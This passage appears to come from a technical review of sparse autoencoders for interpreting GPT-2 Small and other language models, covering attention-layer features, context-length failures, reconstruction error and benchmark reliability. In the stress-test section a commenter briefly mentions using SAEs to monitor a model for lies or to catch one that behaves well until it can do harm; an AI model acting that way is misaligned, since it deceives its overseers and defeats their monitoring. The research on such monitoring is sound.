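The most convincing result in the third post came from comparing two induction heads in layer 5. Language models often have several induction heads, and it was unclear why. The authors looked at the features of head 5.1 and noticed that its strongest examples repeated at least two tokens before the predicted one ("A B C … A B", then C). Head 5.5's examples usually repeated only one.

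They tested the idea without using SAEs. An induction score measures how much attention a head gives to the token that induction would predict. In repeated random text, head 5.1's score rose from less than 0.3 with a one-token match to over 0.7 with longer matches, while head 5.5 scored about 0.7 with just one token. They then took real text with long matches and replaced a token so that only one token of each match remained. Head 5.1's average score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5's stayed at about 0.45. Other researchers had already seen long-prefix induction in a two-layer model, in both heads they studied. The new finding was that two heads in the same layer had specialized differently.

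### Using features to study circuits

The June paper applied the same approach to indirect object identification, the "Alice and Bob" task that Kevin Wang and colleagues studied in 2022. They had found that the induction heads pass on some kind of positional information about the repeated name (Alice), but had not worked out what it was.

Kissane ablated the layer 5 features one at a time at the second mention of the repeated name. Hundreds of features fired there at least once, but only three mattered much. They fired on repeated words that had earlier come just before or just after "and". All three came mainly from head 5.5, so looking at that head's attention alone would have suggested only that it was doing induction.

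The authors also checked this explanation without SAEs. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. One set of prompts had different names and extra text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". With these outputs, the model retained 93% of its usual preference for the correct name, on a scale where zeroing the outputs gives 0%. When the prompts changed only "and" to "alongside", the model retained 43%. The authors claim that the position relative to "and" is the whole signal. This seems slightly too strong, because the model retained 68% when "plus" replaced "and", so other words can partly substitute for it.

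Replacing the attention outputs with SAE reconstructions left the model's performance on the task almost unchanged in layers 1 to 6, but noticeably distorted it in layer 0 and layers 7 to 11. The authors therefore could not trace the whole circuit through features. They suspected that the later layers need many rare features for particular names, which the SAEs had not learned. The last post in the series, *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* (2024), calls the SAEs "unreliable and far from a silver bullet" and advises checking whether an SAE destroys important information before using it. The authors also released a tool that applies DFA repeatedly to follow a feature back through earlier attention layers, using Bloom's residual-stream SAEs. It cannot trace features through MLPs, because MLPs are not linear.

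Anthropic had tried a related approach in March 2024 on an 18-layer model, with an SAE on the residual stream at layer 9. Its example was the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team gave each feature active on "Jordan" the score

a_i d_i · ∇L

Here a_i is the feature's activation, d_i is its decoder direction, and ∇L is the gradient of the model's preference for "basketball" over "golf". The score is a linear approximation of how much the feature contributes to that preference. DFA instead divides a feature's activation among its causes.

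The top feature fired on basketball terms such as "layup" and "point guard". Many later heads used it to make basketball-related predictions, and the same heads did the equivalent with baseball and tennis features. Another high-scoring feature fired on the ends of full names, so Anthropic's team suspected that the model needed some athletes' surnames to recognize their sport. When the team replaced a handful of surnames with "Smith", the model's answers got worse in exactly the cases where the full-name feature had scored highly. Anthropic formed this testable hypothesis from three prompts, while earlier work on the behaviour had used about 1,500 athletes' names.

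### Attention research in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have kept using attention SAEs while trying to fix two of their weaknesses. These SAEs waste features, and they don't explain why heads attend where they do.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for dead features in attention SAEs. Effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of activations uses, was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. An SAE normally starts with random feature directions, and many of these lie mostly along dimensions where attention outputs barely vary, so the features die. Starting the features inside the space that the activations use, together with a different optimizer, cut dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with 1 million features.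 The 2024 SAEs were trained on z vectors, which come before the linear map that causes much of the compression, so this may explain only part of their dead-feature problem.

The second weakness is harder to fix. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Anthropic's Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found attention-output SAEs interpretable but only "moderately useful" for tracing circuits. The SAE features were often easy to guess from the rest of the circuit and did not explain how attention patterns form. The team preferred multi-token transcoders, which learn what information to move and which mixture of the model's existing attention patterns should move it, but still take those patterns as given. Zhengfu He and colleagues went further and replaced the whole layer with thousands of small heads, each with its own attention pattern and writing in a single direction. In 24 automated comparisons with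 attention SAE features, these heads scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in 15.

Both projects also found signs of attention-head superposition. About 25% of the small heads that He and colleagues trained corresponded to several of the original heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each transcoder feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Yet in May 2026 a group at Anthropic that again included Jermyn reported that it had no confirmed example of such superposition in a real language model. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) want evidence of a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear when several are viewed together. The "Which" feature would probably not qualify, since each of its main heads was fairly easy to interpret.

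HeadVis is an interactive tool for studying an attention head across a wide range of text. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one head that helps track line width is clearly polysemantic, since it also links the two halves of years such as 1776 and joins the pieces of long words. Another head, known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, turned out to help the model repeat relevant earlier content in all sorts of text. Entirely different features were active in each setting, but Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, very general role. Someone reading only its top 10 features could easily have called it polysemantic, which is a reason for caution about the 90% figure for GPT-2 Small.

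Luger and colleagues also point out a drawback of building SAE features from single output directions. A head that copies any word has to be split into many features, one for each word it copies. The 450 induction features from the first post may therefore be fragments of one behaviour. The team does not yet know how to find the larger units and suggests trying existing methods on a few early-layer heads that people can already understand by hand.

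## Stress tests: what happened when others used the released autoencoders

Once Bloom's weights were public, other researchers could insert the SAEs into GPT-2 Small, run text they chose and measure how much the model's performance dropped. Sam Marks, who had released the Pythia dictionaries with Aaron Mueller two months earlier, tried this and reported in the comments under Bloom's post that the drop was alarmingly large.

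### Why the loss figures did not match

Marks picked two layers and measured the language model's loss with each SAE's reconstruction replacing the model's activations, first on other text and then on OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had used.

| Layer | Bloom | Marks, first attempt | Marks, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| 7 | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

A loss of 6.45 means a perplexity of about 630, while Bloom's figure means a perplexity of 28. Yet the two researchers roughly agreed on L0 and the size of the feature activations. Marks wondered whether Bloom had counted padding tokens, which would make the loss look too low. Bloom suspected Marks was using the wrong activations or different text, and put the chance of a simple bug at about 80%. Some text Bloom generated from GPT-2 Small with an SAE in place seemed about as good as usual, which would be very surprising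 at a loss near 6.

Logan Riggs found why Marks's figures differed from Bloom's. Bloom had evaluated the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, the same length as in training, while Marks had used much longer ones. When Marks limited the passages to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's. Both sets of figures were correct, but the SAEs failed badly on longer text.

Marks's own Pythia dictionaries were also trained on passages of at most 128 tokens, but the one Marks checked did not fail this way. One likely reason is that the two models represent position differently. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so an SAE trained on short passages never sees the vectors for later positions. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position inside the attention calculation. One reader of *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* thought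 that the combination of learned position vectors and short training passages caused the failure, and that changing either would fix it.

Marks suggested reporting the loss both at the training length and on longer text. Neuronpedia's page for the layer 0 SAE, *0-RES-JB*, lists the context size as 128, so anyone who downloads the SAEs today can at least see the limit.

### How much damage is too much

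Even on short passages, inserting a single SAE raised the loss by up to 0.3. A commenter pointed out that this was roughly the gap between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Tracing a computation through several layers would require several SAEs, and their errors might add up or compound. The Pythia comparison was rough, since those models use different text and a different tokenizer, but Bloom accepted the main point and said that "pretty good" should have read "pretty good as compared to our previous results".

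The argument then moved to whether this mattered. The critic argued that an SAE that loses so much performance may not have found the variables the model actually computes with. Perfect reconstruction is easy on a narrow enough set of inputs. With only a single token, the activation vector itself can serve as the one "feature", and a linear map will reproduce everything the network does with it, but that explanation would be useless on the next token. A network of limited size presumably reuses general algorithms across many tasks, so a correct set of features should work across all of them.

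Those who replied argued that narrower aims, such as explaining one behaviour or monitoring a model for lies, do not require an SAE that preserves performance on all text. A contributor to the attention-layer posts cited the "Which" feature as an explanation that held up without full reconstruction. They also doubted that large models rely on a few general algorithms, since the models may get their abilities from a huge number of crude heuristics.

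In one small experiment described in the thread, an attention head in GPT-2 Small attended to "Mary" rather than "John", and the three most active SAE features were enough to preserve that pattern. When the experimenter replaced "John" with "Martha", preserving it took more features, so a few features may be enough to explain an easy distinction but not a subtle one. I find the critic more persuasive about monitoring, because a monitor has to work on cases that nobody selected in advance.

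Loss recovered does little to settle the argument because the score depends heavily on its baseline. A rise in loss from 3.3 to 3.6 scores about 96% against a baseline loss of 10 from zeroing the activation, but only 82% against a baseline loss of 5 from a gentler ablation.

Some researchers prefer to ask how much training compute a model would need to reach the degraded loss. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Bushnaq reported knowing of no SAE that did better than 10% of the original model's compute, a figure OpenAI reached with a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4. Bushnaq guessed that most would get between 1% and 10%. A reply pointed out that finding the right scaling curve for a given model is typically hard, so these conversions are uncertain. Unlike loss recovered, however, they reflect the fact that small increases in loss take more compute to undo as models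 improve.

### Longer passages and comprehension tests

On 27 February, Anders and Bloom (2024) followed up Marks's finding in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 Small in passages of 1,024 tokens and measured each SAE's performance at every position. L0, reconstruction error and loss were all reasonable up to position 128. Beyond that they rose sharply, most of all in layers 1 to 4, though in some later layers they stayed reasonable until about position 200.

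Activations late in a passage were slightly smaller than those near the start, so larger activations could not have caused the failure. Anders thought unfamiliar position vectors explained most of the failure at layer 0, where the residual stream contains only token and position embeddings. But activations in later layers are about ten times larger, so the position vector is a small part of what those SAEs receive, and Anders doubted that it could directly account for their errors. Nobody in the discussion reported the obvious test of subtracting the position vector before running the SAE and adding it back afterwards.

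The pair also tested SAEs in combination. They replaced the activations at one layer with a reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and gave the resulting activations to the SAEs at later layers. Even within the first 100 tokens, replacing an early layer tended to increase the later SAEs' errors, and most replacements also increased their L0. The layer 9 SAE did badly whichever earlier layer was replaced. The pair were cautious about interpreting these results, but they support the worry that errors build up when researchers trace circuits through several SAEs.

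They then used 1,000 questions from each of two tests with known answers. In Lambada, the model has to predict the last word of a short passage, and GPT-2 Small alone got 26.6% right. Reconstructions from early layers barely reduced its accuracy, while those from late layers reduced it appreciably. Layers 10 and 11 gave about the same loss, but layer 11 gave lower accuracy, so loss was an imperfect guide to accuracy even on this test.

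The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of context before a sentence with a missing word, so its prompts are much longer than the SAEs' training passages. GPT-2 Small got 41.9% right on its own. Its accuracy fell to about 0% with an early-layer SAE, but it kept about two thirds of its usual accuracy with a late-layer one. This reversed the ranking of the layers on Lambada, so a user who had tested the SAEs only on Lambada would have chosen the wrong ones for long documents.

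In the comments, one reader thought the results were encouraging for text like the training data but discouraging for safety uses, such as catching a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm, since those would involve inputs unlike the training data. Another replied that unusual behaviour doesn't necessarily produce unusual activations. That is possible, but the context-length failure is discouraging because it occurred on ordinary web text that differed from the training data only in being longer.

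### Were the errors worse than random?

A month later, in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Wes Gurnee (2024) asked whether SAE errors do more harm than their size would suggest. If x is the original activation and x̂ is its reconstruction, the error has length ε = ‖x − x̂‖. Gurnee compared the effect of replacing x with x̂ to the effect of replacing x with a random vector at distance ε from x.

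The measure was KL divergence, which compares the model's whole set of next-token probabilities before and after the change:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

Here P(t) is the original probability of token t, and Q(t) is its probability after the substitution. Loss depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next. If two models both give that token 30% but differ on the other tokens, their losses are equal, but the KL divergence between them can still be large. One commenter was less sure that an SAE should preserve all these probabilities, since some of the differences may be noise that doesn't need explaining.

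Gurnee tested Bloom's SAEs on 2 million tokens, in 128-token passages so that length would not be a problem. The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the gap, because rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect. Errors accumulating across a passage did not fully explain it either, because a gap of more than two to one remained when Gurnee changed a single token's activation.

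For Kissane and colleagues' attention SAEs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, so in some layers the reconstruction was no worse than random. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap, because replacing one layer's output changes much less than replacing the entire residual stream.

Gurnee listed several innocent explanations despite the post's strong title, including that the random baseline might be poor. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions and the model uses only 500 of them. A random error spreads over all 1,000, so about half its squared length falls in dimensions the model doesn't use. An SAE's error would lie mostly in the dimensions that real activations occupy. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length, so an SAE error would increase it about twice as much as a random error of the same length, even if nothing unusual was happening.

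*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes follow-up work by Stefan Heimersheim and others in which the anomaly disappears with a different baseline. They moved activations along the difference between two real activations instead of in a completely random direction. SAE errors are therefore about as harmful as other realistic errors of the same size, though the new baseline doesn't change how much they raise the loss.

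A commenter had offered another harmless explanation for why SAE errors affect the model more than random noise does. If an SAE has learned the model's true directions but gets the amounts slightly wrong, its errors will lie along directions the model is especially sensitive to. The larger effect might then be a sign that the SAE has learned the right directions.

### Known answers and random controls

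These posts measured how much an SAE loses, but not whether its features are the right ones. To test that, researchers need either a known answer to compare the features with or a control that should fail.

The indirect-object task gives researchers something close to a known answer to check SAEs against. They averaged GPT-2 Small's activations over prompts where the correct name was "John", then subtracted the average over all prompts to get a direction for "John". They used supervised features like this one as a benchmark for SAEs, testing whether the reconstruction preserves the model's ability to do the task, whether editing features changes the answer as intended, and whether a feature's apparent meaning matches its effect. The comparison is demanding because the supervised method starts with the labels that an SAE is supposed to discover.

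Another check is to train many SAEs on the same model and see whether they agree. Bloom had proposed this under the original post, comparing SAEs to DNA sequencing. When researchers later did it and paired up the features of two SAEs as closely as possible, some features had a close counterpart in the other SAE and the rest had no good match. A feature that appears in only one run is hard to regard as a basic part of the language model.

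Some of this disagreement may come from stopping training too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* measured agreement by finding each feature's closest match in another run and averaging the cosine similarities. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries. On one layer of Pythia-410M, SAEs of different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level with enough training. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has trained long enough to find features that another run would also find.

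Comparisons with random models have raised more serious doubts about the field. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied SAEs to transformers with random weights. The usual aggregate scores often did not distinguish these SAEs from SAEs applied to trained models. One suggested reason is that the text itself has sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. A feature that fires on one particular word can look interpretable even if the network does nothing useful with it.

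This undermines dashboards and automated explanation scores much more than the best attention-layer case studies. Ablating the "board" feature had a predictable effect, and researchers traced the feature to an induction head. An untrained network could supply neither result. The paper also accepts that some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but it criticizes using average scores to show that a whole SAE has found such features.

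*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, on synthetic data built from known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of those features. It also tested SAEs on real activations with either the feature directions or the activation patterns fixed at random values. These SAEs matched fully trained ones on interpretability. The random baselines are the more serious evidence because they use real activations, whereas nobody knows how closely the synthetic data resemble a language model's activations.

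Bushnaq questions whether there is always one right set of features to recover. In a thought experiment, a model packs 1,000 animals into a 50-dimensional space whose directions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, and others respond to size. The activation equals a sum of animal features and also a sum of attribute features, so adding both sums gives twice the activation. An SAE has to rebuild the activation just once, so it cannot give every animal and every attribute the value that the model's circuits use. A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are combinations of them. Bushnaq answered that describing the model in attributes alone would make the circuits for animal facts convoluted. If real models work like this, which Bushnaq suspects but has not shown, better training would not solve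 the problem.

### Benchmarks and practical uses

*SAEBench*, hosted by Neuronpedia, was partly a response to these difficulties. It scores SAEs on eight measures instead of relying on reconstruction and sparsity. Its authors include Bloom, Marks, Conmy and Nanda.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* later tested the benchmark itself. It repeated measurements on the same SAE with different random seeds, compared scores with the truth on synthetic SAEs, and checked whether scores could distinguish stages of training. Two measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and the paper advises against using them. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from a few features. Even this measure separated variants of the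 same SAE design poorly, so small differences on a leaderboard deserve little weight.

Practical results also disappointed some of the method's main supporters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from SAEs in 2025. A team member explained that SAEs had failed to help with several tasks, including making a model forget information and detecting concepts in text unlike the training data, and that their few successes seemed niche. The member also thought a really good method would have produced useful applications more easily.

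SAEs are still a reasonable tool for exploration. A supervised probe will usually do better once a researcher knows what to look for, but it cannot help them find the idea. Kissane and colleagues, for example, used SAE features to form a hypothesis about how the two induction heads in layer 5 differ, then confirmed it without SAEs. An SAE that misses many features can still be worth using in this way, provided the final test does not depend on it. It is less clear whether researchers get better ideas from SAEs than from methods that take less work, such as studying a model's answers.

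### A second look at neurons

Bushnaq points out that the model's own units, such as its neurons, already provide a perfect reconstruction, so nobody would need an SAE for that alone, but doubts that anyone would get far in understanding a network through those units.

Researchers tried SAEs because neurons are polysemantic. A neuron might still have several roles across different texts but only one in any given sentence, in which case the context could be enough to tell which. Even then, neurons would only partly replace SAEs, because they exist only inside the MLPs. Bloom and Kissane were trying to decompose the residual stream and the attention heads' z vectors, which have no neurons.
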